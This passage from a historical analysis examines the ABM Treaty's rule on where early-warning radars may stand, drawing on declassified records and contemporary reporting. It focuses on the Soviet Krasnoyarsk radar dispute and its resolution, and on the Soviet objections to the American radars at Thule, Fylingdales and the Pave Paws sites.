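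An inland site reverses these strengths and weaknesses. A radar 1,000 km behind the border, facing toward it with the same lowest angle of 3 degrees, would not detect a warhead flying straight toward the radar on the same kind of path but aimed at a target on the border, because the warhead would never rise more than about 2 degrees above the radar's horizon. However, the radar looks over 1,000 km of its own country, and it could follow a warhead aimed at a city 500 km in front of it down to a height of about 70 km, roughly half a minute before impact.

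A government that only wanted warning usually had good reason to build at the border anyway, because a radar there could detect missiles earlier. After Russia shut down its radar at Skrunda in Latvia in 1998, the battle-management radar near Moscow could cover part of the lost sector. Podvig estimates that it would detect a missile from the North Atlantic two to four minutes later than Skrunda would have, out of a flight time to Moscow of 17 to 22 minutes. The rule was a burden mainly where the border was remote and hard to build on, as in northeastern Siberia. The Soviet Union broke the rule in that case by building one inland radar near Krasnoyarsk instead.

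### Exposure to attack

A radar at the border is also easier to attack. Aircraft and short-range missiles can reach it without crossing much defended territory, and a missile from a nearby submarine can arrive within minutes. A Pechora-class radar is a large target, and it needs both its transmitter and its receiver, which are in separate buildings 0.5 to 1.5 km apart. If one radar is lost, its neighbors may not be able to cover the gap. When the Skrunda radar closed, it left a gap that the radars at Olenegorsk, near Murmansk, and Sevastopol, in Crimea, did not cover.

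A warning radar can tolerate this exposure because its main job is over once it has reported the attack, and even its sudden destruction would serve as a warning. A battle-management radar has to keep working until the last warhead has arrived, while nuclear weapons explode overhead. A nationwide defense that relied on border radars for this would depend on the parts of the system that an attacker could reach first. This helps explain why the United States objected in 1970 to more surface-to-air missiles around the Hen House radars, since better protection would have made them more useful in a long battle.

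The exposure argument is weaker than the coverage argument, because a long-range missile can hit an inland radar almost as easily as one on the coast. Krepon also points out that an attacker might spare the warning radars so that the other side could see that the attack was limited. The limits on coverage apply even if nobody attacks the radar.

### The Soviet ring

The oldest Soviet warning radars were the Hen House type that had worried the American negotiators. In a 1983 report based on satellite photographs, the CIA counted 15 Hen Houses at six sites, eight for tracking satellites and seven for early warning. A Hen House antenna is about 200 meters long and 20 meters high by Podvig's figures. It steers its beam sideways by changing frequency and cannot steer it up or down. Each face covered 30 degrees of the horizon on the two earliest warning radars and 60 degrees on the later ones.

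The Hen House at Mukachevo, in western Ukraine, shows how much notice satellites could give. American analysts first saw it under construction in January 1973, three months after the treaty entered into force, and its exterior was complete by May 1976. According to Podvig, it entered service in January 1979, six years after the first sighting.

The next generation was much larger. The Soviet Union called these radars Daryal, and Western analysts named them after the first site, Pechora. One face covered about 110 degrees of the horizon and could also steer its beam up and down. The Soviet government ordered the first two in April 1975 and approved a further series in September 1979. Work at Pechora began in September 1975, but the radar didn't enter service until 1984, when the program was five years behind schedule.

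Six of the planned sites were broadly consistent with Article VI(b). The directions in this table come from Podvig, and some are estimates. The distances are approximate and based on coordinates from Podvig and the CIA.

| Site | Direction of the face | Nearest foreign border or coast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pechora, northern Russia | North (2°) | Arctic coast, over 300 km | In service in 1984 |
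| Gabala, Azerbaijan | South-southeast (162°) | Iran, 130 km | In service in 1985 |
| Balkhash, Kazakhstan | South-southeast (152°) | China, 450 km | Never operational |
| Mishelevka, near Irkutsk | Southeast (135°) | Mongolia, 200 km | Never operational |
| Skrunda, Latvia | Northwest (308°) | Baltic coast, 50 km | Demolition in 1995 |
| Mukachevo, Ukraine | Southwest (218°) | Hungary, 30 km | Work stopped in 1991 |

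At Olenegorsk, the Soviet Union had also built a trial receiver of the new type, which used the Hen House beside it as a transmitter. The last four sites in the table already had Hen House radars, and each new face pointed roughly into the middle of the sector that the old ones covered, so the new radars could have taken over from them. The completed ring would have given the Soviet Union modern radar coverage in most directions, so some American officials feared that the Soviets were laying the base for a nationwide defense.

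The ring was never finished, partly because so many of its sites were in the border republics. Four of the six ended up outside Russia when the Soviet Union broke up. Latvia insisted that the unfinished radar at Skrunda be demolished, and work at Mukachevo never resumed. Russia kept using the older equipment, probably far longer than its designers expected. *Early warning*, an online survey of the Russian system, lists the Pechora radar and a Hen House at Olenegorsk as still operational in 2026.

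### What the treaty left undefined

Neither the treaty nor its agreed statements define "periphery" as a distance. Atomic Archive paraphrases the rule as requiring radars "along the territorial boundaries", which sounds stricter. A literal reading of that phrase would exclude the radars at Pechora, more than 300 km from the sea, and Balkhash, 450 km from China. The radar near Krasnoyarsk stood about 740 km from the nearest border. A limit of 500 km would have separated it from the six others, but the two governments never agreed on one.

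Even a fixed distance from the border would have been an imperfect test, because the nearest border may not be the one the radar faces. At Podvig's estimated bearing, the Balkhash radar's beam would have crossed some 650 km of Soviet territory before reaching China. Alma-Ata (now Almaty), then the capital of Soviet Kazakhstan, lies almost exactly on that line, about 420 km from the radar. With a lowest angle of 3 degrees, the radar could have detected anything higher than about 36 km over the city. This coverage would have helped only against missiles from the south, and the United States did not charge that the radar violated the treaty. But a rule meant to keep warning radars from defending the interior could have limited how much home territory a radar covered, instead of referring only to its location and orientation.

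"Oriented outward" is clear enough for a radar with one face, but the treaty does not explain whether every face of a radar with several must point outward or only the radar as a whole. This became a practical question when the United States built warning radars with two and three faces. On a straight border, half of the horizon lies outside the country, so a single face that covers 110 degrees can point entirely outward. If two faces together cover 240 degrees, at least 60 degrees of their coverage must fall on home territory. Three faces cover the whole horizon, so half of their coverage points inward. On a cape or an island, more of the horizon lies outside the country.

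Older radars did not have to meet the condition, because Article VI(b) covers only deployments "in the future". The Soviet Union could therefore keep a Hen House face at Mishelevka that, according to Podvig, was operational by 1972 and pointed at a bearing of 70 degrees. A line in that direction crosses more than 2,000 km of Soviet territory before it reaches the Sea of Okhotsk.

The treaty did not settle whether a country could replace such a radar with a new one on the same site. Article VII allows each side to modernize and replace ABM systems and their components, subject to the rest of the treaty, but an early-warning radar is not an ABM component. A government could argue that the site already existed, that the treaty had accepted it, and that both countries were safer if warning systems stayed in good repair. The other side could answer that a new radar is a new deployment, especially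 if a phased array replaces a dish, since Agreed Statement F permits large phased arrays for early warning only as Article VI provides. The question made no difference at most of the Soviet border sites, because a new radar there would have been legal anyway. It mattered for old sites that did not meet the rule, including the American ones in Greenland and England, which were not on American territory.

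## The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Soviet ring of warning radars had a gap to the northeast. To close it, the Soviet Union began building a Pechora-type radar in central Siberia, near the village of Abalakovo, about 200 km north of Krasnoyarsk. American photo analysts put the site about 760 km north of the nearest border. The antennas faced northeast, so the middle of the beam would have crossed more than 3,000 km of Soviet territory before reaching the sea. If this was an early-warning radar, it violated both requirements of Article VI(b), that such radars be located on the periphery of the country and face outward.

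### Why the Soviet Union built it inland

According to Podvig, the Soviet government approved the site in September 1979, in the same plan that added the other new radars to the ring. He doubts that the gap was very dangerous. The only American missiles that could exploit it were the Trident I missiles on submarines in the Pacific, and these were unlikely to be used for a disarming first strike because they could not destroy hardened targets such as missile silos. Soviet planners could therefore have wanted to close the gap without spending much on it.

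A site that the treaty permitted, such as Norilsk in the far north, would have been expensive because it meant building in brutal weather without supporting infrastructure. Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, two former Soviet experts with key roles in the arms control negotiations, describe the decision in their 1995 book *The Big Five*, which Michael Krepon quotes at Arms Control Wonk. After much internal debate, support from Defense Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff decided the matter in favor of Krasnoyarsk. Savel'yev and Detinov call the economic rationale "the determining factor" and add that nobody imagined the political trouble the choice would cause.

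Podvig's history confirms the date and purpose of the radar but not the reason for its location. In his note on the decision, he mentions neither Norilsk nor cost. He does explain that the Soviet Union hoped to avoid being accused of violating the treaty by classifying the radar as a space-surveillance radar, which Agreed Statement F allowed anywhere in the country.

The cost explanation comes from Soviet insiders, who had some reason to prefer it, because saving money sounds better than preparing a missile defense. But the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* quotes an American arms control specialist in the Reagan administration who also thought that a site on the periphery would have come "at somewhat higher cost". An editorial in the same newspaper, *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk*, said that two smaller radars elsewhere could have done the job legally. None of these accounts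 gives a figure for the saving.

### How long satellites missed it

American analysts identified the radar on satellite photographs in July 1983. They described it in the National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a secret report since partly declassified. The frame of the transmitter building was already complete, and workers had filled about three-quarters of the antenna face with transmitting modules. Cloud hid the receiver building in those photographs, and about 90 percent of its frame was standing when analysts first saw it. They expected the finished receiver to be 86 meters high and 95 meters long.

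Nobody had noticed when construction began, so the Center's analysts estimated the date by comparing the transmitter with those at other sites. The one at Sary-Shagan, on Lake Balkhash, had reached roughly the same stage two years after the first disturbed ground appeared there, and the one at Pechora had taken about two and a half years. The analysts concluded that work near Krasnoyarsk had been going on for two to two and a half years, which puts the start in 1981.

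This estimate depends on the comparison with Pechora. The analysts' dates imply that work there began in late 1974, whereas Podvig puts it in September 1975. By his date, Pechora's transmitter took only a year and a half to reach the same stage, and work on the Krasnoyarsk radar could have begun as late as 1982. The Krasnoyarsk receiver also suggests a shorter period, because the one at Sary-Shagan had reached the same stage in about a year. The National Photographic Interpretation Center assumed that both Krasnoyarsk buildings had been started together and that the receiver was 6 to 12 months behind schedule. Construction probably went unseen for one and a half to two and a half years.

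The Los Angeles Times blamed the delay on cloudy weather and the long Arctic night. Cloud certainly played some part. The Arctic night is a weaker explanation, since the site is well below the Arctic Circle, at about 58 degrees north, and gets about six hours of daylight even in late December. Analysts may also have looked less often at a stretch of forest where the treaty allowed no early-warning radar. By contrast, they were able to date the first disturbed ground at Sary-Shagan, which had been a test range for years.

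How much warning the United States lost depends on how long the radar would have taken to finish, and the estimates kept moving later:

| Estimate | Expected date | Time left after July 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| American photo analysts, January 1984 | Exterior complete by 1986 | Up to about 3 years |
| Los Angeles Times, before the talks of March 1985 | Operational in 1987 | About 4 years |
| Congressional visitors, September 1987 | Complete in late 1989 at the earliest | At least 6 years |
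| Soviet experts, October 1988 | Complete after three to four more years of work | At least 8 years |

The last estimate includes time lost to a halt in construction, but Pechora took nine years from groundbreaking to service, and a similar schedule would have brought the Krasnoyarsk radar into operation around 1990. On that schedule, the analysts missed at most about a quarter of the lead time and still had six or seven years left. By the forecast of January 1984, they had found the radar near the halfway point. The chokepoint worked, but with a smaller margin than a planner in 1972 might have hoped for, because satellite surveillance did not detect one of the largest buildings in Siberia until its frame was nearly finished.

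News of the radar reached the public within weeks. The Wall Street Journal's *Soviet ABM Breakout* (1983), an editorial of August 16, gave the radar's location and direction and reported that construction had apparently lasted two years. People without access to secret photographs had to trust American officials until the spring of 1987, when Jane's Defence Weekly printed a satellite photograph from Space Media Network, a commercial company in Sweden. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987), the picture appeared to confirm the American charge. It could confirm the radar's location, which was half of the case, but not what the Soviet Union meant to do with it.

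### Satellite tracking or early warning

Nobody doubted that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a large phased-array radar. Its receiving antenna measured 80 meters by 80 meters, so it would have exceeded the treaty's threshold at a mean power of less than 500 watts. The dispute was about the radar's purpose, because the treaty allowed space-tracking radars of any size.

The Soviet claim that the radar was for space surveillance was partly true, but that was not its main purpose. Podvig thinks that the Soviet Union would certainly have used the radar for space surveillance, a job that Soviet planners had wanted all their large radars to share since 1972.

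The Krasnoyarsk radar had the same design as the early-warning radars at Pechora and Gabala. Its antennas leaned back 20 degrees, like those at the other new sites and the Hen House faces used for early warning. The Hen House radars that tracked satellites combined faces at 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees, which let them follow an object across the whole sky. The comparison is slightly unfair because a Pechora-type radar can steer its beam up and down and a Hen House cannot. But American analysts estimated that a warning radar with a 20-degree tilt could track objects only up to about 65 degrees above the horizon, so it would lose any satellite that passed overhead. A designer concerned mainly with satellites would have tilted the face further back. The radar also faced northeast, where the warning ring had its gap. That direction was hard to explain by satellite tracking, since satellites in low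 orbit cross the sky in many directions.

Soviet experts were still defending the claim on October 31, 1988, at a meeting in Geneva recorded in the State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* (1988). One of them, Sidorov, listed six features that he believed ruled out early warning. The radar's computers could not process large amounts of data in real time or cope with jamming. Its signals were typical of space tracking. It lacked the real-time data link that a warning system needs, protection against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, and its own power source. He estimated that converting it to early warning would take at least three years.

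Four of these six features concerned computers, signals and data links, which a satellite cannot see and an owner can change. Sidorov himself estimated that changing the computers would take two to three years. He considered the other two, the missing shelter and the reliance on outside power, impossible to fix without building a new radar. These two are better evidence, but they bear on a different question, whether the radar was meant for battle management, because that role needs such protection far more than warning does.

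### Whether it could direct a missile defense

The more alarming interpretation was that the radar would manage interceptors. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, argued that such radars "constitute the foundation for any system of territorial defense" (Gordon, 1986, *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*). In 1985 the Los Angeles Times described the radar as able to direct interceptors toward their targets, assess which warheads they had destroyed and run the defense of much of Soviet Asia.

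The case rested partly on the radar's location near fields of SS-11, SS-18 and SS-19 missiles, the kind of target that a defense might protect first. In a 1988 letter to President Reagan, twenty senators, including Bob Dole and John McCain, added that the radar would have about ten times the power of each of the 12 Missile Site Radars planned for Safeguard. They also wrote that the Soviet Union had given up at least six minutes of warning by building so far inland, a strange choice if the radar was meant only for early warning.

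The geometry supports this view more than its critics usually acknowledged. If a warhead came from the northeast toward a missile field 350 km behind the radar, at the usual angle of about 22 degrees, the radar could track it until a little more than a minute before impact, when the warhead passed above the beam. A smaller radar beside the field would then have to take over. The older Moscow system divided the work in the same way. Its Dog House and Cat House radars, with faces tilted at 25 degrees, tracked targets from the horizon until intercept radars could continue. The Krasnoyarsk radar's 20-degree tilt is close enough to do the same. Meter waves also have one advantage against warheads, which are about as long as the wave and so reflect it strongly, whatever their shape.

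The six-minute figure is less convincing. A warhead travels more than 2,000 km over the ground in that time, so the senators must have been comparing the site with one in the far northeast. Norilsk, the legal alternative named in the Soviet account, is only about 1,300 km from the radar, so choosing it would have gained three or four minutes at most.

The radar's long wavelength was a bigger problem. Radars of this type work at 150 to 200 MHz, whereas Dog House and Cat House worked at about 3 GHz, so the Krasnoyarsk radar could locate a warhead only roughly. The defender's own nuclear explosions would make this worse by leaving clouds of charged particles that absorb radar signals. The loss in decibels is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the frequency. A cloud that weakens a 3 GHz signal by one hundredth of a decibel each way would weaken a 150 MHz signal by four decibels,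 or more than half, each way.

Three congressmen, four staff members and two outside scientists could look for signs of protection when they visited in September 1987 at the invitation of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and senior officials. They were the first Westerners at the site. In four hours they saw several floors of the receiver building and two of the transmitter building, took about 1,000 photographs and collected concrete samples. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987), they found cheap materials, shoddy work and no walls reinforced against a nuclear blast. The radar also depended on outside power, as Sidorov later confirmed. The visitors thought the radar was unlikely ever to be usable in a missile defense.

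They also concluded that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time", which does not follow from what they saw. An early-warning radar in that location violated the treaty whether or not it was protected, so the visit could provide evidence only on the charge that the radar was meant for battle management. State Department spokesman Charles Redman replied that nothing in their findings changed the American position. The Los Angeles Times editorial welcomed the tour but said that the poor workmanship added little to what Americans already knew.

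In public, the CIA left the question open. Robert Gates, then its deputy director for intelligence, told Congress that the radar was fixed, open to direct attack and potentially susceptible to blackout from nuclear explosions. But he wrote that such radars "appear less suitable for ABM battle management to some analysts than to other ...". According to Gordon's report, Lawrence Gershwin, the national intelligence officer for strategic programs, told a Senate hearing that the radar could send tracking data to other radars that would direct the interceptors, but that this did not necessarily mean the Soviet Union intended a nationwide defense.

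Gershwin's account is the best supported. The radar was built for warning and would have managed a missile defense battle poorly, especially once nuclear weapons began to explode. It would still have given other radars several minutes of data on warheads heading for Soviet Asia, and would have done this better than the same radar at a legal site. The photo analysts had also concluded in 1984 that its main purpose was warning, and the subtitle of the CIA's *The Krasnoyarsk Radar* (1986) describes the project as closing the final gap in coverage. Few in Washington disputed that the radar violated the treaty. Gerard Smith and Robert McNamara, both supporters of the treaty, criticized the radar in print. Reagan, reporting to Congress on Soviet noncompliance, could cite a Senate vote of 93 to 2 calling for the Soviet Union to dismantle it.

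### What Soviet officials wrote to each other

Some Soviet officials had privately conceded by then that the radar violated the treaty. Vitaly Katayev, a senior adviser to the Communist Party secretary in charge of the defense industry, wrote in a reference note on December 24, 1986, that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced the country's interior to cover the missile threat from the northeast. He also wrote that the Soviet side had repeatedly told the Americans that the radar was for space tracking, and that the Americans disputed this. The National Security Archive later published the note in translation.

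The note is among the best evidence of the radar's purpose because Katayev was not writing for an American audience. It comes from a collection of his papers at the Hoover Institution, which *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (Podvig, 2013) describes as copies of official documents and notes that he took at the time. A radar directed at a missile threat is an early-warning radar, so even the Soviet government's own files contradicted the cover story.

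The leadership took longer to say so. On November 21, 1987, six senior officials, including Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze and Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov, signed a paper on the American charges, which the archive published as *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*. They admitted nothing about Krasnoyarsk, but they set that charge apart by dismissing "all other" accusations as biased. They noted that Moscow had already offered to mothball the radar if the United States did the same with its new radars in Greenland and Britain. They also considered a moratorium of more than a year on work at the site, again in return for similar American steps. As a last resort, they would dismantle the equipment if both countries agreed not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years.

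In July 1988 the Soviet Union publicly offered what had been its last resort. Viktor Karpov, the Foreign Ministry's chief arms control expert, told reporters that it would verifiably dismantle the radar if the United States observed the treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. Three days later Tass, the official news agency, corrected its report of Karpov's remarks to say that the offer covered equipment at the station but not the station itself, according to the newspaper's *Tass Corrects Report on Radar Base Offer to U.S.* (1988).

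Washington was meanwhile arguing over whether to call the radar a "material breach", which under international law would have given the United States the right to suspend the treaty. Powell, then national security adviser, set out the disagreement in a July 1988 memorandum to Reagan, *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*. The agencies agreed that the ban on such radars was essential to the treaty because of the warning it gave. Most thought the work already done near Krasnoyarsk had eroded this warning and was a material breach. Others answered that the United States had known about the radar for years, and that the Soviet Union had apparently stopped work and had hinted it might take the radar down as part of a new treaty on strategic forces.

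No agency wanted to suspend any part of the treaty, and five years after the radar's discovery none had a military response to propose, such as extra missiles or countermeasures. Kenneth Adelman, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had said in 1985 that Soviet noncompliance had not yet harmed American security. One radar without interceptors did not require an immediate military response, so the United States used the time for diplomacy. It refused to conclude new strategic arms treaties until the radar was gone.

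### Reestablishing the lead time

In September 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, proposed turning the radar into an international center for peaceful space research. Shevardnadze pressed the idea on George Shultz, the American secretary of state, in a meeting recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Under the proposal, scientists from many countries would run the center and help decide which equipment had to be removed. Shevardnadze asked why anyone would destroy a radar that scientists could use.

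Shultz answered by explaining the reasoning behind the radar limits, and called the ban on inland radars "a sort of insurance policy" against breakout. He said it did not matter who operated the radar in the meantime, because its owner could convert it back. A space center on the site was acceptable only if the entire radar was removed.

In *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a memorandum to Shultz that month, Nitze and Timbie turned this into two tests. The site must no longer have any early-warning capability, and the time needed to build a forbidden radar there must return to what the negotiators had envisioned in 1972. They wanted both antennas and the buildings that held them destroyed, but the power supply and support structures might be allowed to stay.

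The second test is strict because structures left standing can shorten a later breakout. If a new radar takes nine years to build from bare ground and the remaining structures save five, a breakout needs only four years of work. The other side has then lost more than half of its warning, even though no working radar exists. Removing the transmitters and computers would disable the radar at once, but the buildings were also slow to build. They had to be removed too, because putting electronics back into a finished building takes far less time than starting again, and much of the work would happen indoors, where satellites could not see it.

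At the October meeting in Geneva, William Burns, the head of the American delegation, put the test first among his criteria, saying that any solution "must reestablish the lead time acceptable to the United States". He demanded the destruction of the transmitter and receiver buildings "including their foundations", which went beyond Nitze and Timbie's list. He also ruled out any solution that added new duties to the treaty, such as on-site inspection. This made a research center much harder to accept, because the proposal depended on foreign visitors to show that the radar stayed harmless, while satellites could confirm an empty site without anyone's permission.

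By this standard, the Soviet answers in Geneva weakened the Soviet proposal. Sidorov thought three years of changes would make the radar fit for early warning. His colleague Vasil'yev estimated that resuming and completing construction would take three to four years. Both estimates were less than half the nine years it had taken to build the Pechora radar from the start. Karpov had earlier mentioned a more thorough change, replacing the transmitter's phased array with a dish antenna. That would have ended the radar's use for early warning but left the receiver and both buildings in place.

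Moscow had by then transferred the radar to the Academy of Sciences and asked for similar steps on the American radars in Greenland and Britain. This did not change the radar's lead time. American officials called the transfer an unsatisfactory response, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*.

### The agreement and the demolition

The Soviet Union gave up its conditions in September 1989. At a meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, Shevardnadze told Secretary of State James Baker that the facility was an early-warning radar and that the Soviet Union had chosen the site for convenience and to save money. He said the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar. Krepon attributes the change mainly to Gorbachev's need for a strategic arms reduction treaty, which the radar had been blocking.

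On October 23 Shevardnadze made the admission public in a speech to the Soviet parliament. He told the deputies that while the Soviet Union fought to preserve the ABM Treaty, it had been building a station the size of the Egyptian pyramids in open violation of it. He added that the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters with this station", the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the record, because Katayev had acknowledged the violation in writing almost three years earlier, and Shevardnadze himself had signed the November 1987 paper and argued in 1988 for keeping the building.

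The newspaper reported that construction stopped in October 1988, but Powell's memorandum shows that by that July the Soviet Union was claiming to have stopped work and that American officials had some evidence that it had. If work had stopped by then, the site had been idle for more than a year when Shevardnadze spoke.

Demolition was apparently under way by the autumn of 1990. In October the Moscow newspaper Rabochaya Tribuna published a letter by its military observer about the radar's "sad fate", under a headline about hitting a secret installation with a sledgehammer. The newspaper's readers were still suggesting other uses for the site the following January. FBIS, an American government service, translated their letters as *Alternative Uses for Krasnoyarsk Site Suggested* (1991).

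The gap in the northeast remained after the Soviet Union and the treaty had ended. Russia closed it with a new early-warning radar at Yeniseysk, in the same district as the Krasnoyarsk radar, after the treaty's rule on location had lapsed. Construction began in 2013 or 2014, and the radar started initial operations in December 2016 and full duty a year later. The radar, of the new Voronezh type, took at most about four years to build, less than half as long as the one at Pechora.

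## Disputed American radars at Thule, Fylingdales, the Pave Paws sites and Vardø

While the United States was demanding that the Soviet Union demolish the Krasnoyarsk radar, the Soviets accused the Americans of breaking the same rule. The main charge concerned Thule, in northwestern Greenland, and Fylingdales, in northern England. Both sites belonged to the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System and had held American-built radars since the early 1960s. In July 1983, the same month American analysts discovered the Krasnoyarsk radar, the US Air Force hired Raytheon to replace the old radars at Thule with a large phased array.

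### New radars at old sites

In 1972 both sites used a combination of fixed parabolic antennas and rotating dishes. The new radar at Thule went up on an existing but unused platform, cost $100 million and started work on June 24, 1987. That August the Los Angeles Times' *Radar Warning System at Edge of World Angers Soviets, Eskimos* compared it with the old equipment, which workers were then tearing down:

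| | Old radars at Thule | New phased array |
|---|---|---|
| Main antennas | Four fixed grids, each about 120 m wide | Two flat faces, each about 26 m across, with 2,650 elements |
| Range | 4,800 km | 5,100 km |
| Coverage | 200 degrees | 240 degrees |
| Crew per shift | 26 | 13 |

The base commander told the newspaper that the new radar would do "exactly the same mission as the old radar, only more efficiently." The figures for range and coverage support this. If nothing else in the search equation changed, reaching 7 percent farther over an arc 20 percent wider would take only about 55 percent more potential. The new type of antenna mattered more, because a phased array can track many objects at once and estimate where each will land. This helps a government judge the size and targets of an attack, and a missile defense needs the same information.

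In *The Modernization of the US Radar Installation at Thule, Greenland*, Fischer (1993) examines the Air Force's testimony to Congress and concludes that the Air Force wanted better data for warning and attack assessment, which American plans for fighting a nuclear war required.

Raytheon received the contract for the Fylingdales radar later, in the fall of 1988, and construction of a new building near the old radars began in mid-1989. The radar was therefore still only a design for most of the dispute. It was to have three faces and cover the full 360 degrees.

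### The Soviet argument

Soviet diplomats first raised the two sites in the Standing Consultative Commission in the fall of 1983, soon after the Americans raised Krasnoyarsk there. The charge gave Moscow something to bargain with, but it also had a serious legal basis.

The argument started from Article VI(b), which allows new early-warning radars only along the periphery of a country's own territory. Thule is in Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, and Fylingdales is in Britain, so neither site is on the periphery of the United States. The old radars could stay because the article covers only deployments "in the future", but the phased arrays were new radars of a different type.

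Agreed Statement F bans any phased array above three million watt-square meters, measured as mean power times antenna area, unless an exception applies. Both governments agreed that these radars were mainly for early warning, so the relevant exception was the one for early warning, which refers back to Article VI. The radars were also too large to fall below the threshold, since each face at Thule would cross it at a mean power of less than 6 kilowatts.

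The Soviet leadership's internal paper of November 1987, which the National Security Archive published, makes the charge less carefully, stating that Article VI forbids phased-array warning radars outside the national territory. The charge needs both Article VI(b), which does not mention phased arrays, and Agreed Statement F, which does not mention national territory. Still, the officials were repeating it in a document that Americans were not meant to read, which suggests that it was more than propaganda.

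In a public protest on July 24, 1987, the Soviet Foreign Ministry added that Thule could become part of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's research program for a nationwide missile defense.

### The American argument

The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, the instructions that Reagan approved in August 1988 for a review of the treaty, gives the fullest American answer. It too starts with the words "in the future", arguing that because of them Article VI(b) did not restrict the radars that already stood at Thule and Fylingdales in 1972. It also argues that the United States needed no explicit permission to modernize such radars by replacing them, since neither side had proposed a limit on this and the treaty contains none. The directive adds that the treaty takes the same approach to ABM systems, which each side may modernize and replace.

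Agreed Statement F was the harder obstacle because it specifically restricts phased arrays. According to the directive, Article VI(b) "grandfathers" the two sites, exempting the locations as well as the equipment that stood there in 1972. On this reading, Agreed Statement F bans only "deployments", and new equipment at an exempt site is not a deployment.

The directive also argues that radars in Greenland and England did not conflict with the purpose of the rules, which was to keep large phased arrays with ABM potential out of each country's interior while preserving early warning. Article IX bans ABM components outside the national territory, but according to the directive it did not apply because these were warning radars. The British government took a similar position in Parliament, saying it was satisfied that any modernization of Fylingdales would conform to American obligations (Hansard,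 1986).

The directive's last argument is that the Soviet Union was inconsistent, because Soviet delegates had claimed a right to replace their own aging warning radars with phased arrays. The comparison is weak because most of the Soviet replacements were at border sites where new radars were legal anyway.

Exempting whole sites would also have let Moscow replace the old inward-looking Hen House face at Mishelevka with a Pechora-type radar on the same bearing, covering much of the same region as the Krasnoyarsk radar. Yet the American argument from purpose would have forbidden such a replacement.

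### A divided delegation

The Americans who had negotiated the treaty disagreed about the new radars. Gerard Smith, who led the delegation, thought they were probably violations, as did its legal adviser, John Rhinelander, and its executive secretary, Raymond Garthoff. Sidney Graybeal, another member of the delegation and later the first American representative on the Standing Consultative Commission, strongly defended both.

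In 1987 Rhinelander rated the radars on a scale from 0 (full compliance) to 100 (the clearest possible violation). He gave Thule about 60 and Fylingdales about 70. Early reports wrongly placed the new Fylingdales radar several miles from the old one, which may explain its higher score. In 1990 the record of what the two delegations had told each other on this question during the negotiations was still classified.

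In April 1980 the Air Force told Congress that it had decided against phased arrays at Thule and Fylingdales, partly because of "the potential ABM Treaty conflicts". This testimony has legal weight, because international law treats what a country does after signing a treaty as evidence of what the treaty means. The Reagan administration maintained that its predecessor had approved the new radars as legal, but it was apparently referring to a low-level study without official backing. William Perry, the Pentagon official responsible for treaty compliance at the time, said he had never approved them.

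Perry also joined in criticism by the Aspen Strategy Group, a panel of security specialists, which concluded in 1986 that the treaty "does not provide a strong legal base" for putting phased arrays at the two sites. The group argued that a right to modernize does not let a country replace a loosely limited kind of equipment with a strictly limited one. Otherwise, a country could replace a fixed ABM radar with a mobile one and call that modernization. Brent Scowcroft, the group's co-chairman, became President George H. W. Bush's national security adviser in 1989, but the Bush administration continued to reject the Soviet charge.

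The Soviet Union had the better argument from the treaty's text, but the United States had a stronger case about how much danger the new Thule radar posed. Thule is about 3,400 km from Grand Forks, so a Soviet warhead aimed at Grand Forks would have had about ten minutes left to fly as it passed Thule. The radar, whose coverage ran from the Arctic to the North Atlantic, could not have tracked the warhead's descent. It could have helped direct other radars to the warhead, as any border radar could, but it covered less American territory than a legal radar on the American coast would have.

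Fischer likewise considers the Thule radar unlikely to help a missile defense much and finds no violation of the treaty's spirit. After a debate in early 1987 that Fischer describes as full of speculation and contradictory claims, a broad majority in the Danish parliament adopted a resolution stressing that the radar should not be used in a future missile defense.

### Pave Paws and the view over the shoulder

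The Soviet Union also objected to the four Pave Paws radars, in Massachusetts, California, Georgia and Texas. From 1978 it expressed concern that they could provide the "base" for a nationwide defense that Article I forbids. It pointed out that they resembled Safeguard's Perimeter Acquisition Radar in size and operating frequency. It also objected to their 240-degree coverage, which gave them some view back over the United States.

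The radar in Georgia stood about 250 km from the Atlantic and the one in Texas about 160 km from Mexico, so both had American territory in front of them. But they were closer to a coast or border than the Soviet radars at Pechora and Balkhash, so the Soviet Union had little basis for objecting to their location alone.

The United States replied that the radars were mainly for detecting missiles from submarines, and that they stood on the periphery and faced outward. In its 1988 instructions, the State Department added that the treaty does not mention coverage, and that covering 240 degrees from each site kept the number of sites to a minimum. American officials thought any large array built to find warheads at long range would inevitably resemble the Safeguard radar. They also pointed to differences, above all that Pave Paws was several times less powerful.

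Soviet negotiators could not easily check that last claim, because the same instructions forbade the American delegation to give any information on Pave Paws or to compare it with the Safeguard radar. Soviet delegates cited private contractors' testimony to Congress as evidence that Pave Paws and the overseas radars contained elements that could bring them up to the standard of ABM radars. Washington answered that the quotations were out of context and that contractors did not speak for the government.

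The complaint about coverage pointed to a real gap in the treaty's wording. The complaint about a "base" was harder to defend, because the Soviet Union was itself building large warning radars in greater numbers.

### The offer to trade

In October 1985 the Soviet Union offered to halt construction of its radar near Krasnoyarsk if the United States stopped work at Thule and gave up its plans for Fylingdales. Fred Iklé, the under secretary of defense, rejected the offer in Time's *Reagan Makes a New Offer*, arguing that Moscow was trading "what is clearly a violation for two radars that are fully permitted". The British government told Parliament in July 1987 that such a trade "would not be acceptable", according to Hansard (1987).

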